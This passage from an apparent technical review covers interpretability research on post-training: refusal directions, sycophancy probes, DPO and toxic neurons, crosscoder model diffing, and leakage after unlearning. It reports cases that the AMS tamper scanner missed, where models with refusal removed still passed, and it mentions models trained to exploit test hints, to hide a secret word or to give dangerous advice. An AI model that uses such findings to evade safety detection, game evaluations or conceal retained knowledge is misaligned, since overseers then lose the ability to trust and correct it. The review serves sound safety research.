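The activations still contain the information, since a single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together worked well on each of them, including sycophancy. This general direction was the best for detecting falsehoods, but when Ying and colleagues added it to the activations, the model's preference for correct answers weakened slightly. Adding directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened that preference.

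They suggest that the change in geometry could help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison doesn't establish whether the change in geometry increases sycophancy, sycophancy changes the geometry, or some other effect of training causes both.

### The refusal direction

The base Llama model already refused 21% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for Instruct and 99% for the SFT model. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of the three models, and the base direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two.

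To test intervention transfer, they added each direction to the activations on 100 harmless prompts and measured the fraction of answers that opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot":

| Model being changed | No change | Own direction | SFT direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.01 | 0.59 | – | 0.59 |
| SFT | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Instruct | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

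The base direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. The result was similar in Gemma-2-9B, where the post-trained model's own direction scored 0.75 and the base direction scored 0.09. The gap was narrower in the much smaller Qwen-1.5-0.5B, at 0.68 and 0.27. Du and colleagues concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base direction has "limited forward transferability".

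The 0.85 for the SFT model doesn't fit this summary well. The base direction made the SFT model refuse more often than it made the base model refuse, even though the two models' refusal directions have low cosine similarity. Du and colleagues call the result abnormal and suggest that the SFT model is especially prone to refusing and that DPO later reduced this tendency in Instruct. Comparing these checkpoints can't test this explanation, because Meta's Instruct model wasn't trained from Tulu-3-SFT, and the two differ in their fine-tuning data as well as in whether they went through DPO.

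The choice of token positions and the base model's different chat template could also have affected the results. For each model, Du and colleagues used whichever token position gave the most effective direction. All three Llama directions came from layer 11, but from the fourth-to-last token in the base model, the second-to-last in the SFT model and the last in Instruct. Activations at different positions carry different information even within one model, so part of the difference in angle may not come from training.

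They also added each direction at its original length. If the base model separates harmful from harmless prompts less strongly, its vector will be shorter and have a weaker effect. It was long enough to make the SFT model refuse, but Instruct may need a longer one. Repeating the test with the base direction at several lengths would show whether the 0.08 came from using the wrong direction or from using a vector that was too short.

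### Training methods compared from the same starting point

A fairer comparison applies several kinds of training to the same base model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They used ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method similar to DPO that doesn't need a frozen reference model.

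In all three model families, each training method shifted the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the resulting directions also differed from one another. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the directions from training on reasoning. In Gemma's later layers, for example, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell gradually from 0.8 to 0.72.

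Patching also showed that the components with the strongest effect on refusal depended on both the training method and the model. In Llama, a single attention head had the strongest effect after ordinary SFT. After training on reasoning, the strongest effect came from an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. In Qwen, MLP layers had the strongest effect under all three methods.

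The controls were imperfect. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 prompts, while the SFT data contained 20,000. Nguyen and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so it isn't clear how far the direction would move if training were repeated with another. Even two runs of one finished Gemma model, with the same settings, gave different refusal decisions on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

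### Whether refusal has one direction

Comparing the refusal direction in two models makes most sense if each model has only one. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a single direction controlled refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Later researchers accepted that one direction can control refusal but questioned whether it is the only one.

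Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting means. They found several independent directions, and also whole cones of them, meaning that any mixture

> r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

of some perpendicular vectors b also controls refusal. They also showed that perpendicular directions can interact. An intervention along one may change how strongly later layers represent the other, because the layers in between are not linear. A cosine similarity of zero is therefore not enough to show that two directions belong to separate mechanisms.

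*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. But adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, both for prompts it should decline and for harmless ones. The choice of direction had more effect on the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

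A shared component could explain both results. Suppose each direction is an equal mix of a common vector c and a vector of its own, all perpendicular and of length one:

> d₁ = 0.71c + 0.71e₁ and d₂ = 0.71c + 0.71e₂

The cosine similarity of d₁ and d₂ is 0.71² ≈ 0.5, yet adding either one moves the activations by 0.71 along c. If c determines whether the model refuses and the rest of each direction determines how it refuses, the two directions will produce the same number of refusals in different styles. Joad and colleagues found support for this in a feature dictionary, where the categories shared some refusal-related latents but not others.

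Subtracting one mean activation from another gives only one of the many directions that can control refusal, and which one depends on the prompts. A low cosine similarity between a base model's direction and a post-trained model's is therefore weak evidence of a change on its own. The failed intervention on the Instruct model is better evidence. The successful intervention on the SFT model shows that a direction can keep its effect even when the angle between the two models' directions is large.

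### Toxic features after DPO

A related question is whether preference training removes a harmful feature or only stops the model from using it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave an influential early answer for GPT-2 medium, a small language model. They started from the fact that the output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

> MLP(x) = Σ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

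The vector kᵢ determines which inputs x activate neuron i, the function f turns kᵢ · x into an activation, and vᵢ is the vector the neuron adds to the model's activations. Lee and colleagues trained a probe for toxic text and picked the 128 vectors vᵢ closest in angle to the probe. Several of them promoted insults and swear words.

DPO cut the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.45 to 0.21. Yet every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic vectors were practically unchanged. Tiny changes in many earlier weights had shifted the input x so that the toxic neurons were less active. If kᵢ · x falls from 2 to −1, for instance, the neuron adds almost nothing, even though kᵢ and vᵢ have not changed. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses toxic features without removing them.

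Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from these neurons. In the original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. This produced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

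Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the activations away from the toxic direction, and the rest moved them toward it. When Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts away from the toxic direction, toxicity fell more than with DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two. This is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because they selected neurons by the direction of their shifts and left out those that counteracted the effect.

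The later work supports the claim that DPO leaves toxic features in the weights, because the vectors vᵢ were almost unchanged in all four models. It contradicts the simpler explanation that toxicity falls because a few toxic neurons become less active.

### Detecting altered safety training

If safety training leaves a recognizable trace in activation space, its absence could reveal that someone has tampered with a model. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes AMS, a scanner from Google based on this idea. It uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. AMS finds the difference-of-means direction, projects the activations onto it and computes

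> separation = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless) / pooled standard deviation

A separation above 3.5 counts as a pass and one below 2 as critical. The table shows six of the 14 models that Messenger tested, with the rate at which each complied with 20 harmful requests:

| Model | Separation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 4.66 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 | 57% |
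| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.69 | 75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.39 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B with refusal removed | 4.54 | 100% |
| "Uncensored" fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.45 | 97% |

Messenger classified each of the 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13. AMS was right for 10 models, whereas calling every model safe would have been right for seven. One of the four errors was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which AMS flagged although its category was "instruction-tuned". The flag seems more informative than the label, since the model's compliance rate was 95%. The most serious errors were the last two models in the table, which AMS passed even though they complied with nearly every request.

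The measurements are also noisy. Resampling the 16 pairs gave 95% confidence intervals with a median width of 3.4, about as large as the passing threshold. Across the 14 models, higher separation went with lower compliance (r = −0.55), but the rank correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

A second check compares a model's direction with that of a trusted copy, and passes the model if their cosine similarity is above 0.8 and the separation changes by less than 20%. Messenger counts this check as having caught the altered Gemma model, because the similarity fell to 0.70 in some layers. But at the layer AMS would normally use, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation changed by about 15%, so the model should pass under the stated rule.

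The altered Llama model passed both checks. Its refusal direction stayed close in angle to the original, and harmful and harmless prompts remained well separated, but the model no longer refused. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how later parts of the network turn the information into an answer, although Messenger didn't verify this.

Messenger also infers from the base models' low scores that they never learned to represent harmful and harmless content separately, but the data don't establish this. A difference-of-means direction can separate the two groups poorly because activations vary a lot within each group, even if a fitted probe could tell them apart. Du and colleagues found a direction in the same base Llama model that made it refuse 59% of harmless prompts, so the model must already have had some mechanism for refusal.

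### How far the findings extend

The truth results come mostly from statements that are clearly true or false, and the six datasets in the probe-transfer test included none of the negated sets. In Laubrock's experiments, several base models answered poorly on negated statements even when probes could classify those statements correctly. Good transfer on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" is only weak evidence that probes would work on disputed claims, half-truths or errors in a long argument.

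In the patching and truth-intervention experiments, Du and colleagues put four worked examples before each statement so that even the base model would answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". But giving every model the same examples could make the models behave more alike than they do in ordinary use. For the truth direction itself, the paper's main text says the prompts included examples, while its appendix says they didn't.

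Most of the models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. Many newer models also reason at length before answering. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, training on reasoning produced the most distinctive refusal directions, so results from older chat models may not apply to these newer models.

It is hard to tell from public checkpoints which kind of training caused a change. An Instruct model has usually gone through SFT, preference training and sometimes other stages, with data that its developer hasn't released. Separating their effects requires checkpoints from a single training run. Pretraining data can also complicate the comparison between base and Instruct models. Google filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data, and Alibaba included instruction-following examples in Qwen2's. A refusal direction in such a base model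 may partly result from safety measures, which would make the effect of later safety training look smaller than it is.

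## Counting the features that chat training adds

Because a feature dictionary needs no labels, it could reveal something unexpected that chat training added to a model. One can train a single dictionary on a base model and its chat version together, then count the latents that seem to exist only in the chat version. In the first such dictionaries, this count overstated the number of features that training added, because most of those latents were also present in the base model.

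It is also unclear what counts as adding a feature, because training can create, strengthen or reroute one. Training creates a feature for "the user has stated something false" if only the chat model has a direction in its activations that carries this information. It strengthens the feature if both models have the direction but the chat model's activations move further along it. It reroutes the feature if both models have the direction, but different inputs activate it in the chat model or later layers use it differently. Any of these changes could make the chat model correct its users more often.

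### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the joint dictionary, called a crosscoder, in a preliminary research note from Anthropic. It takes the activation vectors of both models, h_base and h_chat, at the same layer and the same token of the same text. A shared encoder combines the two vectors into one activation fⱼ for each latent:

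> fⱼ = max(0, u · h_base + v · h_chat + constant)

where training sets the vectors u and v and the constant separately for each latent. Two decoders then rebuild the models' activations from the same list of f values, apart from a constant vector for each model:

> h_base ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …
> h_chat ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

Each latent therefore has one activation but two stored vectors, b for the base model and c for the chat model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as

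> ‖error in h_base‖² + ‖error in h_chat‖² + λ · Σ fⱼ (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

The last term is the sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty because it adds up sizes without squaring them.

If a concept exists only in the chat model, the base decoder has no use for it and b should shrink to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of the two vectors, which gives the score

> ½ · ( 1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖c‖, ‖b‖) )

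The score is 1 if b is zero, 0 if c is zero and 0.5 if the lengths are equal. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) called a latent chat-only if it scored at least 0.9 and shared if it scored between 0.4 and 0.6. They then asked whether a latent with no base vector might still have a counterpart in the base model.

### How the penalty produces false novelties

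They identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can remove a base vector that should be there. The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and a parallel vector of length 0.4 to the base model's. The correct score is 0.8, too low for the chat-only label. Let f = 1 and λ = 1. Storing the full base vector adds 0.4 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.4² = 0.16 to the squared error. Storing a shorter version also gives a higher total loss than leaving it out, so b goes to zero. The chat vector shrinks too, but only from 1 to 0.5. The score is now 1, so a concept that training only strengthened is labeled chat-only.

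Latent decoupling can happen even when the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept has the same vector of length 1 in each model, with f = 3. A single shared latent has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The crosscoder could instead use one latent with only a chat vector and another with only a base vector, each with a penalty of 3 × (0 + 1) = 3. The rebuilt activations and total penalty are the same, but the dictionary seems to contain one feature unique to each model.

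These solutions have the same loss, but a limited dictionary size can make the wrong one more likely. If the concept is sometimes active in both models and sometimes in only one, an accurate description needs three latents: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. The two exclusive latents alone achieve the same loss and leave room in the dictionary for something else.

Penalizing the length of the two vectors taken together, instead of the sum of their lengths, would discourage this. The penalty for the shared latent in the example would then be 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2, less than the 6 for the split pair. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that such a penalty produces no exclusive latents. Penalizing the summed lengths encourages the separation that makes the crosscoder useful for comparing models, but also causes the errors.

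### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues' check, latent scaling, ignores the base decoder and goes back to the base model's activations. For each suspected latent, it finds the multiple of the chat vector that best fits those activations:

> β_base = the β that minimizes Σ ‖ β · f(x) · c − h_base(x) ‖²

The sum runs over many tokens x. A second fit, to the chat model's activations, gives β_chat. The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat should be near 0 for a feature new to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models share equally.

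For example, suppose a latent is active with f = 1 on 100 tokens, and c has length 1. If the chat model represents the concept at strength 2 on all 100 tokens, β_chat is 2. If the base model represents it at strength 2 on only 60 of them, β_base is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the ratio ν is 0.6. The ratio would be the same if the base model represented the concept at strength 1.2 on all 100 tokens. Latent scaling can thus show that a feature isn't new, but an intermediate ratio doesn't distinguish strengthening a concept from rerouting it to more tokens.

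Fitting the chat vector to different parts of the base activations shows which artifact occurred. After complete shrinkage, the concept is in the error, the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. In the shrinkage example, the ratio computed on the errors is 0.4. For this calculation, Minder and colleagues leave the latent itself out of both reconstructions. After latent decoupling, the concept is in the reconstruction because other latents have reconstructed it, and the ratio computed on the reconstructions is 1.

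### How many latents survive

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. With the L1 loss, 3,176 latents were labeled chat-only. Excluding the 2,132 of these with a ratio above 0.6 leaves 1,044, about a third. Stricter thresholds left far fewer.

They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK. Instead of penalizing the lengths of the vectors, it keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch of text, about 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. A weak base vector then costs nothing to store, so there is no pressure to shrink it. Splitting a shared concept uses two of the limited places where one would do. The table compares the two crosscoders:

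| Loss | Chat-only by score | Of these, ratio above 0.6 | All ratios below 0.2 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 | 13 | 201 | 982 |
| BatchTopK | 134 | 1 | 301 | 979 | 2,035 |

The BatchTopK label is much more reliable, but it misses many latents that latent scaling would accept: 301 pass even the strictest threshold, and only 134 have the label. Depending on the loss and the threshold, the same pair of models has from 13 to more than 2,000 chat-specific latents. Another group labeled 265 latents as chat-only in an L1 crosscoder for the same layer, which had fewer latents and no chat formatting in its training text, but none of these figures is a count of the features that training added.

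The L1 crosscoder also wrongly labeled latents as new in models other than Gemma. In two Llama models, at least half of its chat-only latents failed the check. In a model further trained on medical text, 235 of 246 failed, and in one given extra reinforcement learning on reasoning, 58 of 59 did. The BatchTopK crosscoder labeled no latents as new in either of these specialized models.

The count of zero may be too low, because BatchTopK ranks latents by their combined value to both models. A shared latent that removes 0.6 units of error from each model therefore ranks above a chat-only latent that removes 1.0 unit from one. When Minder and colleagues ranked the latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no additional latents passed the check.

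Competition for places also affects what the exclusive latents represent. In Anthropic's own models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on seemingly unrelated text. They reproduced the higher frequency with artificial data when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450. When there are few places, an exclusive latent seems to get one only if it covers several concepts. Reserving some latents for shared features, and penalizing those latents less, made most of the exclusive ones interpretable.

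### Whether the surviving latents affect the output

Minder and colleagues tested the latents' effect by trying to turn base activations into chat activations. They ran text through the base model up to the middle layer, added the chat vectors of selected latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. To measure how much of the difference was still missing, they computed the KL divergence of this output from the chat model's normal output.

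For BatchTopK, they took the 3,176 latents with the highest scores and split them in half by score. Over the second to tenth tokens of the response, adding the upper half reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the lower half reduced it by only 6%. When they split the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents the same way, the upper half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the best half did almost as well as BatchTopK's, so the L1 crosscoder had learned real differences that the length score did not identify.

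Someone who looks only at the latents of either crosscoder could miss about half of what makes the chat model behave differently. Using every latent reduced the divergence by 78% over those early tokens but by 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the dictionary failed to rebuild reduced the divergence slightly more than the dictionary itself did.

Much of the difference also occurs at a few token positions. About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's turn from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations only at those tokens worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the best half of the latents.

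The BatchTopK latents are easy to interpret. One is active on "What is the current Gold price?", which Gemma can't look up, and inactive on "What determines the current Gold price?" Several concern refusal, including one that is active on "I really don't like french people!" but not on a question about building a bomb. Two other latents are active when the user states something false. A plausible description is weak evidence by itself, since dictionaries trained on random networks can also score well on interpretability.

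There is direct evidence that two of the refusal latents affect the chat model's responses. Minder and colleagues added each latent's chat vector to the activations for "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful requests, the model began by declining to give instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, it began by warning against harmful generalizations, though this took five times the latent's maximum observed activation. In both cases, the model still went on to discuss cheesemaking. Minder and colleagues didn't publish a similar test of the false-information latents, so the effect of those latents is known only as part of the larger set.

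### New features or old ones in new places

A latent that passes latent scaling and changes the output may still not be new. Latent scaling tests the base model only on tokens where the latent is active. If training made an old direction respond to new inputs, that direction will be inactive in the base model on those tokens, and the ratio will be near zero. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't distinguish this from a new feature.

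Their L1 crosscoder contained probable cases of such reuse. They found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. If latent decoupling had produced all of these pairs, the two latents in each pair should be active together. But in about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different text. The two models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

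Artificial data support this reading. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated two models with the same features and varied how often each feature was active in both models at once. When a feature was rarely active in both at once, the crosscoder represented it as exclusive to one model, even though both models had it. The researchers suggest this could partly explain why their real base and chat models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, many of them active in similar contexts.

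Refusal latents look specific to chat models even though some base models already refuse harmful requests. This could be because training attached an existing tendency to new triggers instead of creating it. Testing this would require finding the latent's direction in the base model on text where the base model uses it.

### Narrow training leaves unusually clear traces

Researchers can check these tools on models whose training is known. They often make such models by fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow task, but these models may be too easy to interpret. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some gave dangerous advice, some played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a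 preference for cats from training on number sequences.

They ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the task. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations:

> δ = average of ( h_tuned − h_original )

They then translated δ into related words, which for the cat model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice produced an investment pitch.

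A language model acting as an investigator used these results to guess what each model had been trained on. When it could also ask the models five questions, it identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of them. An investigator without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces.

The likely cause is overfitting. When every fine-tuning document is about baking cakes, the model can lower its loss by moving its activations toward that subject on all text. Replacing the part of the fine-tuned activations along δ with the original model's made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents for all three models tested, but improved predictions on ordinary text for two of them.

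Mixing in pretraining data mostly removed the traces. Even one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly reduced them. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the general subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. A tool that works on a narrowly trained test model may therefore fail on a model that learned the same thing as part of broader training.

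### Looking for small changes with a crosscoder

Standard crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow training, because these contribute little to the total reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss for the difference between the models:

> ‖ (h_tuned − h_original) − Σ fⱼ (cⱼ − bⱼ) ‖²

Here b and c are a latent's vectors for the original and the fine-tuned model. The sum leaves out the 20% of latents reserved for shared features, so only the remaining latents can account for the difference. The training text also includes answers generated by each model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more visible.

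Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten narrowly trained models and examined the three highest-ranked latents for each. In all ten models, adding or subtracting the vector of at least one of these latents changed the relevant behavior. Crosscoders with reserved shared latents but no difference term found such a latent in six models, and BatchTopK crosscoders in at most five. Usually only the top-ranked latent had a systematic effect, so even with this method, counting exclusive latents overestimates the number of meaningful changes.

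A control with two identical copies of a Llama model produced no false novelties. This version of the length score is 0.5 for equal vectors, and every non-shared latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506. The control is useful evidence that the added term doesn't create false differences, but identical models are an easier test than models with many harmless differences. The ten successes also come from the same four kinds of narrow training, which leave unusually clear traces.

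One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but accepted it when Kassem and colleagues added the latent's vector to its activations. The vector for bad advice similarly made original models give harmful answers. The researchers interpret the bad-advice direction as an ability that was already present but inactive, which would mean that fine-tuning activated the ability more than it created it. The baking claim is harder to explain this way. The added vector may simply push the original model toward agreeing with claims about hot ovens, even if the model never stored this one.

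### Applying the base model's dictionary to the chat model

If chat training mostly reuses old features, a dictionary trained only on the base model should still fit the chat model. In 2024 tests, it often did. Researchers replaced the activations at one layer of Mistral-7B's chat version with vectors rebuilt by a dictionary, leaving out a small number of extreme activations. The base model's dictionary raised the chat model's prediction loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for a dictionary trained on the chat model. The base dictionary explained less of the variation in the activations, 61% compared with 69%. It didn't fit the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training. In later tests on models fine-tuned for code and mathematics, the fit also depended on how similar the activations had stayed to the base model's.

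A good fit shows that most of the old features still describe the chat model, but the dictionary could lack a rare new feature and this would hardly affect the average fit. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore continue training the base dictionary after fine-tuning and look at which features change.

A poor fit is also hard to interpret. In *Believe it or Not*, presented at ICML in 2026, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions. They measured the change with transcoders, which are similar to feature dictionaries but predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding its activations. The transcoders came from the original model, so their errors on the trained model indicated where its computation had changed. The change specific to the hints was about a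 tenth of the total change from reinforcement learning, and the transcoders couldn't separate it from harmless changes in answer format.

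## What probes find after unlearning

A claim that a model has forgotten a fact can mean that the model no longer gives the answer, that its activations no longer contain the answer when someone asks the question, or that its weights no longer store the answer. In the third case, rewording the question or asking it repeatedly will not produce the answer.

A model can meet one of these standards and miss another. If unlearning blocks a fact only when the question is in English, the activations for the English question could lack the answer, although the weights still store it and the model still gives it when asked in French. Activations can also contain information that the weights never stored. For example, a classifier shown a photograph of a truck gets information about the class from the image itself. But a question about the year of a stag party doesn't contain the year, so if a probe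 produces it, the year must come from the model's weights or from the probe.

The easiest way to stop a classifier from predicting a class is to change only its output layer. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) sets the forgotten class's output weights to zero and its bias to −10⁹, so the network never predicts that class. Accuracy on the class falls to 0%, but the hidden activations don't change, so a probe of any hidden layer gives exactly the same result as before.

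### How an output layer can ignore the answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues proved a theorem about the same gap in language models. The last step of such a model computes one logit per token as WR + b, where R is the final activation vector. Suppose the answer S to a question shifts R along a direction v of length one:

> R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ) · v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average activation, μ_S is the average position along v for the answer S, ζ is random variation along v with variance τ², and ξ is everything perpendicular to v.

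They call v ε-insensitive if moving one unit along it changes every logit by the same amount, give or take ε. The softmax function cancels the shared change, just as it cancels a function added to every logit, so only the leftover ε can affect the output. The theorem then gives two bounds:

> I(S; R) ≥ ½ · log( 1 + N(μ_S)/τ² )
>
> I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Z is the next token, and C is the text before it. N(μ_S) is the entropy power of μ_S, which equals its variance if μ_S is normally distributed.

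For a normal distribution with variance 1, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the activations carry at least ½ · log 2 ≈ 0.35 nats (half a bit) of information about the answer, while the output carries at most 0.01² = 0.0001 nats. Training could shrink ε to zero by changing only the output layer, which would leave the information in the activations unchanged.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that any unlearning method does it. It also idealizes the network by treating ζ and ξ as independent of the prompt, whereas in a real network the prompt determines the activations. Only the second bound holds the prompt fixed. The first bound also drops to zero if S has a limited number of possible values, such as a list of years, because the entropy power of such a variable is zero. The activations can still carry information about S in that case. For example, with two equally likely answers at μ_S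 = 1 and μ_S = −1, and τ² = 1, they carry about 0.34 nats.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) gives a simpler construction that avoids these assumptions. It takes a vector z that the output layer maps to zero (Wz = 0) and adds it to the activations for every input in the forget set. The outputs stay exactly the same, but a linear probe can detect the shift.

### Answers recovered from earlier layers

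To see whether real unlearning methods leave such a gap, Reisizadeh and colleagues tested two Llama models. They used a 1-billion-parameter model for TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, with a forget set of 400 questions about 20 of those authors. For MUSE-News, they used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned a set of BBC news articles. MUSE-News includes one task with 100 questions about the news and another in which the model continues 100 articles from their opening words.

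At each layer, a probe copied from the model's output layer was trained on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested on the other 20%. On TOFU, a second language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. On MUSE-News, each answer was scored by its overlap with the correct words.

On TOFU, intermediate layers leaked more than the output for nearly all the methods. On the MUSE-News continuation task, the original model's output scored 56.3. Three of the five methods cut this to 0.3 or less, but probes still recovered a significant amount of the articles' wording from several layers. On the MUSE-News questions, probes of the last few layers did better than the output for every method. In the stag-party example, the probe three layers below the output gave 2005 for two other methods as well as NPO. Those two models answered 2001 and 2000.

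The unlearned models also revealed some of the removed material in their answers. On the MUSE-News questions, they scored 38.7 to 53.4, compared with 63.7 for the original model. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and estimated that the best score among 64 attempts was 83.3 to 93.2 for the unlearned models and 96.4 for the original. Much of what the probes recovered may therefore be available to anyone who asks often enough, although some of the best answers among 64 attempts could be lucky guesses. Tests of hazardous knowledge showed similar leaks, and brief further training on part of the forget set often restored removed material.

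RMU, which steers activations toward random targets, had done well in an earlier probe test. *The WMDP Benchmark* attached linear probes to the unlearned model's layers, and the probes answered multiple-choice questions poorly. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues used probes that write out whole answers, RMU leaked more than NPO and a related method, even though it had lower multiple-choice accuracy than either.

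The new probes are also linear layers, so the difference comes from the task. A multiple-choice probe picks one of a few options from the activations at a single position, so unlearning can defeat it by scrambling the ranking of those options. A probe that writes answers reads new activations for every token, and each token it writes goes back into the model as input. If it gets the first word of a name right, the lower layers may help it produce the rest. The two tests also come from different papers, which trained their probes on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one of these causes.

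### Whether the answer came from the unlearned data

A probe can show that a model has retained information after unlearning only if the probe didn't learn the answer itself, a model that never saw the data would fail the same test, and the unlearned model could still use what the probe found.

Even with some questions held out, the probe may learn answers from the questions it is trained on. TOFU has about 20 questions per author, and the paper describes a split by question instead of by author. The probe could learn an author's country or genre from some questions and use it to answer others. An output layer for the 7-billion-parameter model has about 131 million weights, which is ample capacity for this. Holding out whole authors or adding a control task with random answers, like the one Hewitt and Liang used, would make the test stricter.

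The stag-party example shows why a comparison with a model that never saw the data also matters. Newspapers widely covered Elton John and David Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005, so a language model could know about it from pretraining and place the stag party in 2005 without seeing the article in the forget set. Unlearning that article could therefore succeed without removing the answer. TOFU's invented authors mostly avoid this problem, though even an invented name can suggest a nationality.

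Reisizadeh and colleagues show that a trained probe can extract more information than the model's output reveals. Probing the retrained baseline would show how much of that information came from the forget set, but they didn't do this.

### Forgotten classes in image classifiers

Retraining takes much less compute for small image classifiers, so several studies of them include the baseline. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed one or more classes from networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. They then froze each network and fitted a new linear classifier to its last hidden layer, using images from every class, including the forgotten ones.

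The table shows the percentage of test images from the forgotten classes that this probe classified correctly. The unlearned networks themselves got at most 5.5% of these images right, and usually less than 1%.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
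| Random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 57.8 |
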